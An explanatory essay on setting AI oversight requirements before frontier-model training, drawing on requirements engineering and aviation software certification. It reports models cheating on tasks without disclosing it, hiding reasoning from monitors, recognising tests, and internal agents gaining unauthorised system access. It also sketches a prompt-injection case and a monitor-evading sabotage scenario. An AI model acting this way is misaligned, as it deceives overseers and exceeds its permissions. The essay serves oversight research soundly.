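# Writing oversight requirements before training frontier AI models

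## Why the timing of oversight requirements matters

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train these models. They fix the structure of a very large computation, run text through it, and let an automatic procedure adjust billions of internal numbers (the parameters, or weights) until the output becomes useful. Because engineers don't write the resulting behaviour line by line, they can't check it by reading the code. Oversight is the work of gathering evidence about what the model is doing, by watching it work, testing it, or going back through the records after something has gone wrong.

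Developers usually decide how to oversee a model after training it, when they find out what their tools can detect. They could instead write oversight requirements before training. An oversight requirement is a checkable statement of what people or tools must be able to see, understand or reconstruct about a model. With the requirements already written, developers can rule out designs that would fail them.

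Engineers in other fields routinely build for oversight. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives the example of the speedometer, which lets a person judge speed better than the unaided senses can. A garage could easily add a speedometer to an old car, but much of what makes today's AI models understandable to people is a by-product of how developers built and trained them, and nobody knows how to add it later.

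### Written reasoning and its readers

The most useful of these by-products is the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer or action. Delaney, Guest and Araujo explain in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* that AI models, like people, need to work through complex problems in steps, so someone who reads the steps can intervene when the steps express a worrying intention.

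A monitor is a person or, more usually, a program that reads a model's reasoning, actions or internal states to detect misbehaviour. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the typical arrangement, in which one frontier AI agent reviews the actions and reasoning of another. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools, such as running code. Companies, governments and outside testers already use such monitors during training, evaluation and deployment, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models.

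Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating. When UK AISI tested whether models cheat by exploiting flaws in a task or its environment, every model it tested tried to. The models did not reliably report the cheating when asked, and their chains of thought often contained no reasoning about it. A monitor that reads only the chain of thought would miss cheating that doesn't appear there, but one that also reads the model's actions might catch some of it. Monitorability is therefore a matter of degree and depends on what the monitor can read.

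Latent reasoning is reasoning that a model carries out in its internal numerical states without writing it out, so no one can follow it by reading the model's text. Every model does some of it, since each word of output takes a great deal of computation to produce, so the important question is how much a model can accomplish this way. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an account of UK AISI's latest results by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that with no written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested before it was about six minutes. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that Astra, which went on sale in September 2026, was more capable but also harder to monitor, and the model drew criticism for this.

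### What each stage of development settles

The making of a model runs through five stages, and at each one some choice that bears on oversight becomes expensive to undo.

The first design choice that affects oversight is the architecture, the fixed structure of the model's computation. In choosing it, designers decide how much the model can compute before it has to produce a readable word, and whether it stores memories as text or as lists of numbers. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes the extreme case, an architecture that lets a model reason entirely inside its internal state. If such architectures replace current ones, developers will lose readable reasoning, one of the strongest sources of oversight. Architecture is also the hardest choice to reverse, because the weights work only in the structure they were trained in. A developer who wants to change the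 architecture later will usually have to redo most or all of the training.

Next, in pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous quantities of text. Developers track progress by perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better. This stage seems neutral, but it affects oversight. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracked two measures that OpenAI calls imperfect proxies for monitorability. No-CoT capability is what a model can do without writing out a chain of thought, and CoT controllability is how far the model can control what its chain of thought contains. Lower perplexity and some architecture changes were associated with better reasoning without written steps. Training on text generated by other models could raise controllability. The perplexity finding makes it hard to write rules for this stage, because low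 perplexity is the whole aim of pretraining and no developer will give it up. The choice of data is easier to constrain, but it is hard to reverse because the influence of any one batch of documents ends up spread across the weights.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and the procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The key choice for oversight is what the score depends on. Suppose a developer marks the model down whenever its chain of thought mentions a forbidden shortcut. The model may learn to avoid the shortcut or only to avoid mentioning it, and the developer can no longer tell which from the text alone. Removing the penalty later does not restore the text as independent evidence. The developer can go back to a copy of the model saved before the penalty was introduced, but this discards all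 the training since then, and the loss grows every week the run continues.

A developer's own staff use a model well before its public release, often on the company's own software. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) observes that risks now emerge earlier, during development. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) opens its account of the year with an example of this, in which OpenAI's internal agents worked for several days to gain unauthorised access to systems belonging to OpenAI and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) defines loss of control inside a company as a condition in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes that AI makes to internal code and processes in time to prevent serious harm. Missing records are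 the main thing that cannot be fixed later. If nobody logged which version of the model changed which file, and on whose instruction, no later investigation can recover that information, and further changes accumulate in the meantime.

Even after release, the last stage, a developer that runs the model on its own computers and sells access can still change some of its oversight, such as by replacing a monitor or keeping logs for longer. Once it publishes the weights for anyone to download, it cannot attach a monitor to the copies. If a model keeps learning after release, its weights change between sessions, so customers are no longer using the version that was tested.

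### Monitoring, explanation and audit

Oversight requirements fall into three kinds, depending on what the overseer must be able to do. The examples below are illustrative, and their numbers are arbitrary.

A monitoring requirement covers how well misbehavior is detected while the model is working. For example, one might require a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions to flag at least 95 of every 100 planted attempts to cheat on a programming task, and to raise a false alarm on no more than one in 100 honest attempts.

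An explanation requirement concerns why the model did what it did. For example, when the model advises an engineer to shut down a server, a tool must identify which parts of the input the advice depended on, and changing those parts must change the advice. The second condition matters because a model can give a plausible account of its reasons that has little to do with the computation behind its answer.

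Under an audit requirement, an investigator from outside the team must be able to use stored records to establish which version of the model took a given action in the past year, what instructions it had, and which tools it used.

The three requirements depend on the model's design in different ways. An architecture that hides reasoning could make the monitoring requirement impossible to meet, but the audit requirement would still mostly work because the model's actions would be logged. Auditors would know what the model did but would have to guess why.

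A requirement sets the result that a model must achieve in an evaluation, which measures the model once it is finished or half-finished. If testers run the planted cheating attempts and the monitor flags 91 of 100, that is an evaluation result. It counts as a failure only if someone had already written down a requirement of 95. Without that requirement, people will argue about whether 91 is enough at the worst moment, when the model is complete and the money has been spent. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the same distinction in its table of research areas, where specification defines a system's purpose, design and implementation build it, and verification assesses whether it works as specified.

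A policy names who acts on the result and what they may do. For example, it may allow a safety committee to hold back release until the monitor reaches 95. Frontier developers publish policies of this general sort, called frontier safety frameworks, which set out the risks or capabilities that trigger particular safeguards. If a policy has no requirement, the committee must decide case by case what counts as good enough. A developer can impose a requirement on itself without a law, and UK AISI states that it is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers.

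Writers use "oversight" in different senses, which can mislead readers. Manheim and Homewood reserve "control" for operational measures taken before or during use to prevent failures, and "oversight" for governance and after-the-fact review. On their account, oversight can prevent failures only if it has some control to act through, just as an alarm prevents nothing if nobody can stop the machine. UK AISI uses "oversight" more broadly, for the ability to detect undesired behaviour or properties at any point, which is the sense that fits requirements on a design.

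### How oversight may be lost

*Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 UK AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, is the fullest survey of what current oversight depends on. It draws on a literature review, the team's own analysis, and interviews with 25 experts from frontier developers, government, non-governmental organisations and universities. The report examines five sources of evidence about a model: its behaviour, its chain of thought, its internal activations and circuits, the form of its memory, and training that aims to make it honest. For each, it covers which property of current models the method relies on and how that property could fail.

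They found more than twenty "degradation pathways", or ways oversight could weaken, and rated each for likelihood and severity. "Likely" means a 55 to 75 per cent chance that the problem reaches the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research. The worst severity grade means the pathway would substantially compromise an oversight method and leave no clear fallback. They conclude that current oversight will probably erode unless someone intervenes, and that newer methods are not mature enough to replace it.

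Where a pathway starts matters a great deal for requirements written before training. Several pathways start with a designer's decision. In a summary posted on the discussion site LessWrong, Jordan Taylor names memory stored as vectors (lists of numbers) instead of text, and weights that keep updating between sessions. Using an architecture for latent reasoning is another such decision, as is training against the signal a monitor will later rely on. A requirement could forbid any of these outright, and an engineer could check compliance against a design document before training began.

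Other pathways come with greater capability. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, which undermines audits, and no clause in a design document would stop that. The same is largely true of tasks that grow too difficult for people to follow. Reinforcement learning is an intermediate case. It may shift a model's internal concepts away from human ones, which could defeat tools that read its internal states, though the experts disagreed about how far that will go. A design rule could most cleanly block the pathway created by latent reasoning architectures, but that pathway may never open, since the experts also disagreed about whether these architectures will take over.

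These are expert judgements, and some of the experts work for the companies whose methods they were judging. Measurements have since begun to appear. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, reported from pre-release tests that many of the properties behind monitorability are weakening, some faster than they had expected. But according to 凤凰网, the tests measured, among other things, models' growing ability to solve problems without written steps and to leave specified content out of their reasoning on request. Both abilities can grow through ordinary progress in training, without any designer choosing to hide anything. The strongest evidence of decline therefore concerns changes that a ban on particular designs would do least to prevent. To address them, a requirement would have to set a limit on the measured property itself.

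The May report advises developers to preserve oversight "by design where possible". Taylor summarises this as keeping text-based reasoning and memory, holding the most informative and fragile signals out of training so that they stay independent, and storing logs good enough to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose signatories include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had already asked developers to consider how their development decisions affect monitorability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended in January 2026 that monitorability become a key metric in decisions about development and deployment. OpenAI, which issued guidelines for its own training runs in 2026, calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is acceptably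 safe for a stated use.

All of this advice asks developers to give weight to monitorability. A developer can do so conscientiously and still choose a design that is harder to monitor because it performs far better on everything customers pay for. A requirement is supposed to rule out that choice, or at least make someone accountable for it. Which requirements can a developer set early enough to change a design, and would the developer keep to them?

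## How a requirement is written so that it can be checked

Before training, there is no model to test for sabotage, so an engineer can check only the plans for how the model will store its memory, what its rewards will depend on, and what the logs will contain. To set a useful requirement this early, the developer needs an argument that people could catch sabotage by any model built to those plans. That argument will rely on facts the developer doesn't control.

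Requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering that deals with what a system is for, has a standard way to set out such an argument. The software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson published it in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997).

### Assumptions, specification and requirement

Zave and Jackson separate the machine, which the developer builds, from the environment, the part of the world that matters to the project. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a page of course notes, summarises their definitions. A requirement, R, is a condition in the environment that the customer wants to hold because of the machine. Domain assumptions, W (for "world"), are statements about the environment that hold whatever the machine does. A specification, S, describes what the machine must do, in terms that a builder can implement directly. The developer looks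 for a W and an S such that

W, S ⊢ R

The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from W and S by deduction alone. (Other authors write E, K or D for W.) *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) describes Zave and Jackson's view that requirements engineering is finished once someone has found a suitable W and S. The remaining work is largely the technical matter of building S.

*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) uses a lift as its running example. The customer wants the car to stop at the floor a passenger asked for. The controller can only switch the motor and read the sensors, so S requires it to start the motor upwards, wait for the sensor at the right floor to come on, and switch the motor off. According to W, the sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops, so it halts a quarter of an inch below the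 floor. If wear let the car coast 14 inches instead, it would halt nearly six inches too high, even though the controller had done everything in S.

Jackson says the requirement, R, must follow without any knowledge of the environment beyond what W states. If a reader has to supply a fact from memory to complete the deduction, W is missing that fact.

### A worked example: flagging sabotage

The same three letters fit an oversight requirement.

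- R: the monitor flags planned sabotage before it takes effect.
- S: the model writes its reasoning in ordinary text, the text reaches the monitor unedited, and training does not reward the text for its appearance.
- W: tasks hard enough to do serious harm need written reasoning.

How much the model can do without writing anything down belongs in W, the world, even though the developer builds the model. Jackson treats the boundary of the world as relative. For someone writing the core of an operating system, the other programs on the same computer are part of the environment. Similarly, an AI developer chooses the architecture, the rewards and the route from the model to the monitor, but finds out only afterwards how much the model can do without writing anything down.

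If a model is planning sabotage serious enough to matter, W implies that it can't work out the plan without writing. S implies that this writing is ordinary text, that it reaches the monitor untrimmed, and that training didn't reward the model for making it look innocent. The monitor therefore receives the plan and flags it.

Writing the argument out this way shows several gaps. The monitor has to recognise a plan when it reads one, and it has to read the text before the model acts. A model that must write to solve a problem might still leave out the incriminating part, and UK AISI's tests suggest that models are getting better at this. W also covers only serious harm, while R covers any planned sabotage, including minor kinds that a model could carry out without writing anything down. To fix these gaps, the developer would narrow R to sabotage that could cause serious harm and add a clause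 to S that holds back each action until the monitor has read the reasoning behind it. The developer would also add to W two assumptions that were unstated in the original version, that the monitor recognises written plans and that the model writes down the part that matters. A sceptic could then challenge each assumption separately.

Now suppose that W is false, and a new model can carry out harmful tasks of the relevant difficulty without written working. This is plausible, given the mathematics problems that GPT-6 Astra solved that way. The new model still writes ordinary text, which reaches the monitor unedited, and no reward has ever depended on that text. An inspector who checks S line by line will therefore find that the developer met it in full. But the model plans the sabotage in its internal states and writes only about the legitimate part of the job, so the monitor raises no alarm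 and R fails. The developer can't tell from the monitor that this has happened, because it would also raise no alarm if the model were behaving well.

A better monitor wouldn't help if it still read only the text. Jackson describes a similar case, in which a customer wants a lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment can't tell one passenger from another, so no controller can meet this requirement without different equipment. For a model that plans silently, the equipment to change is the model itself or whatever reads its internal states. This is the best reason to ask about oversight before choosing the architecture.

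A developer can look for weak assumptions in W in advance by supposing each doubtful one false and working back to the conditions that would make it so, as the requirements researcher van Lamsweerde recommends in *From Worlds to Machines*. His example is a car that releases its own handbrake when the motor speeds up, on the assumption that a faster motor means the driver wants to start. But on a hot day the air conditioning also speeds up the motor. He suggests that a similar false assumption may also explain a serious airliner incident at Warsaw. He distinguishes laws of nature, which always hold, from hypotheses, which usually hold, and from expectations about how people will behave, which may need procedures to back them. The W in the sabotage example is a hypothesis, and it gets weaker as models improve.

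### What can be checked before, during and after training

The statements in the example become checkable at different times. An engineer can tell from the design whether the model can carry reasoning forward through any channel other than text. Checking whether a reward depended on the text requires looking at what happened in the run, and nobody can measure how well the monitor catches sabotage until there is a model to watch. The table sorts some candidate requirements by when they can be checked. The numbers are again arbitrary.

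| When | Candidate requirement | What the checker examines |
|---|---|---|
| Before training: facts of design | The model carries memory between steps as text | Architecture description and code |
| Before training: facts of design | The model can do only a stated amount of computation between readable words | A calculation from the architecture |
| Before training: facts of design | The log format has fields for model version, instructions and tools | The format itself |
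| During training: facts of process | No reward depends on the reasoning text | Reward code, its change history and reward logs |
| During training: facts of process | Staff record every change to data or rewards, with a reason and an approver | Change log, compared with the settings the run used |
| During training: facts of process | The developer keeps a copy of the model from before each change of reward | The stored copies |
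| After training: behaviour | The monitor flags at least 95 of 100 planted sabotage attempts | A test of the finished model and its monitor |
| After training: behaviour | The model fails specified hard tasks when it may not write out its reasoning | A test of the finished model |
| After training: behaviour | An outside investigator can trace a sampled action to a model version and its instructions | A trial investigation |

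Facts of design are easy to check, usually with a plain yes or no, but they are the furthest from what people care about. Text memory, for example, matters only if W connects it to catching sabotage. Design rules also break a sound principle from the software engineers Parnas and Clements, who argue in *A Rational Design Process* that every statement in a requirements document should be valid for all acceptable products and depend on no implementation decision. A ban on vector memory is an implementation decision, and it could exclude a design that people could have overseen well another way. A developer who wants a check before training has to accept some of that risk.

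The training process needs its own checks because a run can depart from its plan, for instance when an engineer adds a reward in week six to fix an annoying behavior in the model.

Tests of behaviour come closest to R itself, but they come after the developer has spent the money. They also produce percentages, which are hard to fit into the scheme. Van Lamsweerde notes that requiring success in at least a certain share of cases makes the deduction much more complicated, and that engineers have little support for handling it. If the monitor catches 95 of 100 planted attempts, any conclusion about real attempts is a statistical inference that rests on assumptions about how closely the planted attempts resemble them.

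W is awkward because the developer can test what a model does without writing only on a trained model, so a rule set before training depends on something the developer can't yet check. The developer can extrapolate from its previous model, but Astra's leap past earlier models shows how wrong that estimate can be. It makes sense to turn W into a requirement of its own, as the table does with the hard tasks, test it on copies saved during the run as well as on the finished model, and decide in advance what happens if the requirement isn't met.

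### Why learned components resist specification

A reviewer can check ordinary code against the specification, S, but cannot check a trained model's weights this way. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes the model as a specification learned from data, so a system may behave wrongly even when the code is technically correct. *How Mature is Requirements Engineering for AI-based Systems?* (2024), a review of the field, found the most challenges in specification, including entanglement, in which a minor change to one requirement can dramatically alter others.

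Vague words already made requirements hard to check before machine learning, which makes the problem worse. Jackson warns that even "flight" is ambiguous in an airline's software, because it's unclear whether a cancelled flight counts as a flight. "Sabotage" is ambiguous too. If a model deletes a failing test so that its program appears to work, two graders may well disagree about whether that counts. Even when people agree on a definition, engineers can't observe a quality such as robustness directly, so they choose data and a metric to stand in for it. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that this choice can introduce a mismatch between what they measure and what they meant.

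Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, keep Zave and Jackson's scheme but expect it to fail repeatedly. They built an automated braking system with a learned component to detect pedestrians, and tested it in simulated driving scenarios. A program generated the scenarios, varying the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction. They looked for scenarios within the system's intended conditions in which it met its specification but still broke the requirement. The failures included scenarios with small children, people crossing from left to right, and bad weather. They attributed the failures in extreme fog to a badly drawn boundary around the intended conditions.

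Engineers can repair each real failure in three ways. They can change S, for instance with new training data; restate R; or specify more exactly the conditions under which the system is supposed to work. In the sabotage example, changing S might mean designing the model with a limit on its opaque serial depth, which is how much it can compute without passing through text. Restating R would mean requiring less, perhaps only that the monitor flags sabotage that takes many steps. Specifying the conditions would mean confining the model to jobs in which silent planning couldn't do serious harm.

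The third repair is the easiest to abuse, because a developer can dismiss any failure by declaring it out of scope. Bennaceur and colleagues guard against this by stating the limits explicitly. They don't claim that their search finds every failure, since it covers only the kinds of variation that someone thought to describe. The list of those kinds is manageable for a braking system, but nobody has a comparable list for a general-purpose model that writes software and runs other programs.

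Some engineers now write the test first and treat it as the specification, which *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) calls evaluation-led development. The requirement is a reference set of examples, a scoring guide and a threshold. The team keeps these under version control and tests the system against them throughout its life. This at least gives everyone the same number to discuss, and it is the closest thing in the literature to the pass mark of 95.

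Practice is much looser. Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues (2026), in *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down*, followed a Brazilian government project that sorted citizens' policy proposals by theme. From 43 project documents they reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria, of which the team had formally recorded only 40 per cent; they then interviewed six of the people involved. Most of the requirements emerged after modelling had begun. The most important one, the list of themes, started as a government vocabulary that the team used for comparison and later became the standard for judging results, but no requirements document recorded the change. People accepted the results based on a mixture of metrics, expert judgement and politics, with no shared threshold. This is one small project, and the study's lead researcher worked on it. Still, most of the requirements went unrecorded even though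 the stakes were modest and nobody had much reason to hide anything.

Requirements for explanation are even harder to define precisely. Jackson limited his scheme mostly to what a system does, and was inclined to leave out demands such as "the operator interface must be easy to learn". A demand that people be able to understand a model's reasoning is of that type. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) makes it more definite by specifying who the system must be explainable to, in what context, and with respect to what. A tester can't check "the model is explainable", but could design an experiment to check that "an on-call engineer, during an outage, can tell from the explanation which log entries led the model to recommend a shutdown". *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026) finds that how well engineers word such a requirement strongly affects whether anyone can build and test the feature.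 Explanations can also harm performance, security and development budgets, according to research that *Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) summarises, so a developer who leaves the requirement vague will find reasons to sacrifice it for those other goals.

### The missing layer and traceability

*The Missing Layer* (Kumar and Jha, 2026) argues that AI oversight has no established form for written requirements. It divides oversight into five layers. People must be able to observe what an AI agent does (legibility) and state what they want in a form that a machine can check (specification). Something must stand between the agent and whatever it can affect (mediation), someone must assess whether the agent behaves as intended (evaluation), and problems must reach a person who can act (escalation). The other layers depend on specification because it defines what a monitor should flag and what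 score an evaluator should accept.

Kumar and Jha argue that specification has not become an engineering discipline. They searched tools for building agents, languages for writing access rules, published training documents and similar material for four signs of maturity: a shared vocabulary, design principles, standards for combining specifications, and governance practices such as review and sign-off. They found none. Individual engineers typically edit an agent's instructions as they see fit, without the controls that a company would apply to a database. Kumar and Jha concede that they did not conduct a structured survey and can report only what they failed to find.

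In one invented example, a financial firm's assistant summarises the news and drafts emails to clients. An attacker plants an instruction in a news story, the assistant drafts an email urging a client to wire money, and a busy manager sends it. The logs show the assistant's reasoning, and the assistant has used only the tool it was supposed to have. But nobody has written a rule that the assistant may use news in summaries but may not recommend actions based on it.

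Kumar and Jha propose six design principles, all borrowed from older disciplines. People who know the subject should be able to write the specification themselves (elicitability). Specifications from different teams should combine without contradiction (composability), and the same word should mean the same thing in each (conformity). Specification writers should assume that the agent or an outsider will try to break the rules (adversary-awareness). Every enforcement decision should lead back to the rule behind it (traceability), and rules should change only under a named authority (governability).

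Adversary-awareness is especially important in the sabotage example. A specification that holds only when the agent cooperates, in their terms, describes intended behaviour but does not constrain actual behaviour. The added assumption that a model writes down the important part of its plan depends on the model's cooperation, and the developer should say so explicitly.

The principle a training project could adopt most directly is traceability, which means recording a link from each requirement to the design choice that serves it and the test that checks it. Van Lamsweerde would also link the assumptions, so that when one stops being true, engineers can find every specification that depended on it. If a test on a half-trained model showed it solving the specified hard tasks without writing, someone could use these links to see within minutes that an assumption behind the sabotage requirement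 had failed and that text-only monitoring no longer satisfied the requirement. Kumar and Jha also ask for links from a system's actions back to its rules. When a system blocks an action, its record should include the version number of the rule, and that number should lead to the exact wording and the person responsible. If either link is missing, an investigator can't tell which rule was in force.

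Their evidence that anyone can build this is thin. Their prototype, for agents that load data into warehouses, has no measured results yet, and they chose that field because it already has decades of precise rules. All their worked specifications govern what an agent may do in use, not how a developer trains a model. They also expect too much from written specifications. They argue that models tend to behave differently under test because no specification requires them to "behave consistently across contexts". A developer could easily write that requirement, but it is hard to design a check that the model can't recognise as a test.

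### Can requirements come first?

Many software engineers would object to settling requirements before design, for reasons Parnas and Clements gave in 1986. The people who commission a system don't know exactly what they want. Builders learn many of the relevant details only as they go, and some of what they learn invalidates the design. Outside circumstances change, and teams bring favourite ideas or reuse old software to save money. Parnas and Clements write that no one has ever derived a system neatly from a statement of requirements, and that probably no one will.

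Nuseibeh (2001) argues in *Weaving together requirements and architecture* that teams that insist on finishing the requirements first produce "artificially frozen" documents. Most projects work on requirements and architecture at the same time, because a candidate architecture may rule out some requirements and users often recognise what they want only when they see a prototype. In his "twin peaks" model, developers do this deliberately, moving back and forth between the two and adding detail to each. The Brazilian classifier developed in much the same way, though nobody planned it that way.

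The objection refutes any claim that a list written before training is complete and that a model satisfying every item must therefore be acceptable. It weakens a single requirement much less. A rule against vector memory still excludes vector memory, even if the developer has forgotten many other requirements.

Training also differs from the projects these writers had in mind because a developer can't rework the architecture in the middle of a large run. The back-and-forth has to happen earlier, in small trial runs, where a team can try an architecture, test how well a monitor works on it, and revise both. But a small model can't do the hard tasks at all, so these trials reveal little about whether a large one could do them without visible reasoning.

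Parnas and Clements still advise teams to write the requirements document that an ideal process would have produced. Where information is missing, the writers mark the gap and carry on, expecting changes. They list the likely changes, correct later documents when they find a mistake, and record each alternative they rejected and why. Parnas and Clements's evidence is a requirements document for the software of the A-7E aircraft, which testers and maintainers were still using years after the software entered service. It is a single case, and Parnas helped to write the document, but it shows that an early document can stay useful while the system changes.

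The developer should keep every earlier version of the requirements and record who approved each change, why, and which test results they had already seen. Parnas and Clements advise otherwise. When a change invalidates a document, they want the team to rewrite it as though the change had been the original design, because maintainers need to understand the program and not its history. That would be dangerous for oversight. If a monitor scores 91 and the developer then lowers the pass mark from 95 to 90, the rewritten document will show a model that passed. Lowering the mark may be right if the test turns out to be faulty, but outsiders can judge that only if they can see the earlier versions.

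Nuseibeh left open which classes of requirement are more stable. For frontier models, requirements about records look the most stable, since investigators will want to know which version acted and on whose instructions, whatever the architecture. Pass marks will change as tests improve. The assumption that a model can't cause serious harm without written reasoning is probably the least stable, and developers will have to test it again with every new model.

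## What safety-critical software practice has learned about requirements

Aviation has more than forty years of experience with a scheme like this. Aircraft makers write down what their software must do before they write it, and a regulator that isn't satisfied can refuse to certify the aircraft. This has made them good at building software that meets its requirements, but it has done less to ensure that the requirements and their underlying assumptions about the world are right.

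### How regulators approve aircraft software

Most airliner software follows DO-178C, a standard published jointly by RTCA in the US and EUROCAE in Europe. The first version appeared in 1982 and the current one in 2011. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats it as an acceptable way, though not the only way, to comply with the airworthiness rules (*Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, 2017). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes the same position. Under its *AMC 20-115D* (2017), a company that prefers another method must show that the method is equally safe and get the agency's approval.

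A company that chooses DO-178C has to meet every objective that applies to its software's level. Safety engineers set that level through a hazard analysis. They work out what would happen to the aircraft if each function failed or misbehaved, and base the level on the worst outcome.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
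| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries, or a crew that can barely cope | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: much smaller safety margin or much higher workload | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: inconvenience, such as a change of flight plan | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

The biggest jump in objectives is from Level D to Level C, partly because developers at Level C must also write detailed low-level requirements and check the code against them. Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but someone other than the author must carry out many more of the checks. NASA researchers Holloway and Graydon (2018) found in *Explicate ’78*, a study for the FAA, that everything Level A adds concerns confidence in the evidence.

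Developers must also link each requirement to the one above it, to the lines of code that carry it out, and to its tests and their results. Suppose an aircraft has to warn its pilots before it stalls, which happens when the wing meets the oncoming air at too steep an angle. A high-level software requirement might be to shake the control column whenever this angle passes a set value. A low-level requirement below it might specify how to average the last few sensor readings. Under the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), inspectors check compliance mainly by sampling, for instance by following one requirement down to its test results.

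Reviewers can also follow the links in the other direction, from any line of code to the requirement it serves. Code that serves no requirement may implement an unintended function, and DO-178C requires developers to provide confidence that the program contains none.

Before coding begins, the developer should agree on a Plan for Software Aspects of Certification with the certification authority. A consultancy's *Plan for Software Aspects of Certification Document Review Checklist* (2023) lists what the plan should include: what the software does, how the design keeps faults from spreading, which rules apply, how the developer will show compliance, and what assurance level each function should have and why. Separate plans cover development, verification, version control and quality assurance.

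Under the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2011), officials reviewed these plans as soon as the developer had finished them, to judge whether following them would meet every applicable objective. They typically held further reviews when about half of the requirements, design and code was ready, when about half of the testing was done, and at the end. They started early to reduce the risk that a planning decision would make an objective impossible to meet. An AI developer has the same reason to settle its oversight requirements before choosing an architecture.

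The FAA has since relaxed this timetable. Its *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017) removed part of the chapter on reviews to allow more flexibility. Under the 2018 version, the number of reviews, "if any", depends on factors such as the software level, the novelty of the design and the developer's experience. Officials can also delegate reviews to approved specialists, some of whom work for the developer.

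### Building the wrong thing correctly

Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the argument, implicit in DO-178C, that meeting all these objectives makes software safe. Its two premises are that the high-level requirements properly express what the aircraft needs from the software and that the finished program meets them. Both premises are about correctness, but the conclusion is about safety, so the argument works only if a separate safety process has already put everything needed for safety into the system requirements. If that process misses a hazard, a developer can follow DO-178C perfectly and still correctly implement a bad requirement. In Zave and Jackson's terms, DO-178C covers the specification, S, and leaves the domain assumptions, W, to someone else.

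Engineers often add requirements during design that don't come from a higher-level requirement, such as a rule for averaging sensor readings. DO-178C requires them to pass these "derived requirements" to the safety engineers, who can check whether an addition creates a new hazard.

For many of DO-178C's objectives, Holloway and Graydon found no stated reason why meeting them is enough. The committee that wrote the standard agreed that nearly all of them were needed but often disagreed about why. This makes the standard hard to copy selectively, because an outsider can't tell from the text which parts matter most. An AI developer would do well to record the reason for each requirement while the people who wrote it still remember.

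The best-known evidence about faulty requirements comes from a 1993 study by Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, who examined software errors that engineers had found while integrating and testing two space probes, Voyager and Galileo. A 2017 blog post by acolyer, *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, gives the sample as 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo, all with potentially significant or catastrophic effects. Lutz found that these errors arose most often from mismatches between the documented requirements and what the system needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the spacecraft.

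Lutz's sample probably exaggerates the share of errors that come from requirements, because earlier tests have usually removed many ordinary coding mistakes by the time engineers integrate a system. But it shows which errors survive ordinary testing. A test based on a faulty requirement will pass faulty software. Engineers also cannot get every requirement right at the start. Lutz and Mikulski (2004) report in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* that engineers on complicated systems such as spacecraft keep discovering requirements after deployment.

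Industrial accidents point the same way. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) analysed failures of control systems, the equipment that runs industrial machinery and plant. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) keeps the analysis from the first edition of 1995 unchanged. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, it covers 34 incidents and assigns each a primary cause:

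| Phase in which the primary cause arose | Share of 34 incidents |
|---|---|
| Specification | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

The 44 per cent figure represents just 15 incidents. HSE also wrote the booklet to raise awareness of preventable failures, so its cases may not be typical, and choosing one primary cause per incident takes some judgement. The percentages therefore shouldn't be read as accident rates. Even so, specification was the primary cause of far more incidents than design was. Changes to systems already in service were the primary cause of about one incident in five, a figure that deserves more attention than it usually gets.

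### The Boeing 737 MAX

A wrong assumption and a late change both contributed to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Boeing gave this version of the 737 larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how the plane handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the angle of attack became too high. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, false readings from one sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly until the crew lost control. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. MCAS responded to the false readings as Boeing had designed it to in both crashes, which killed 346 people.

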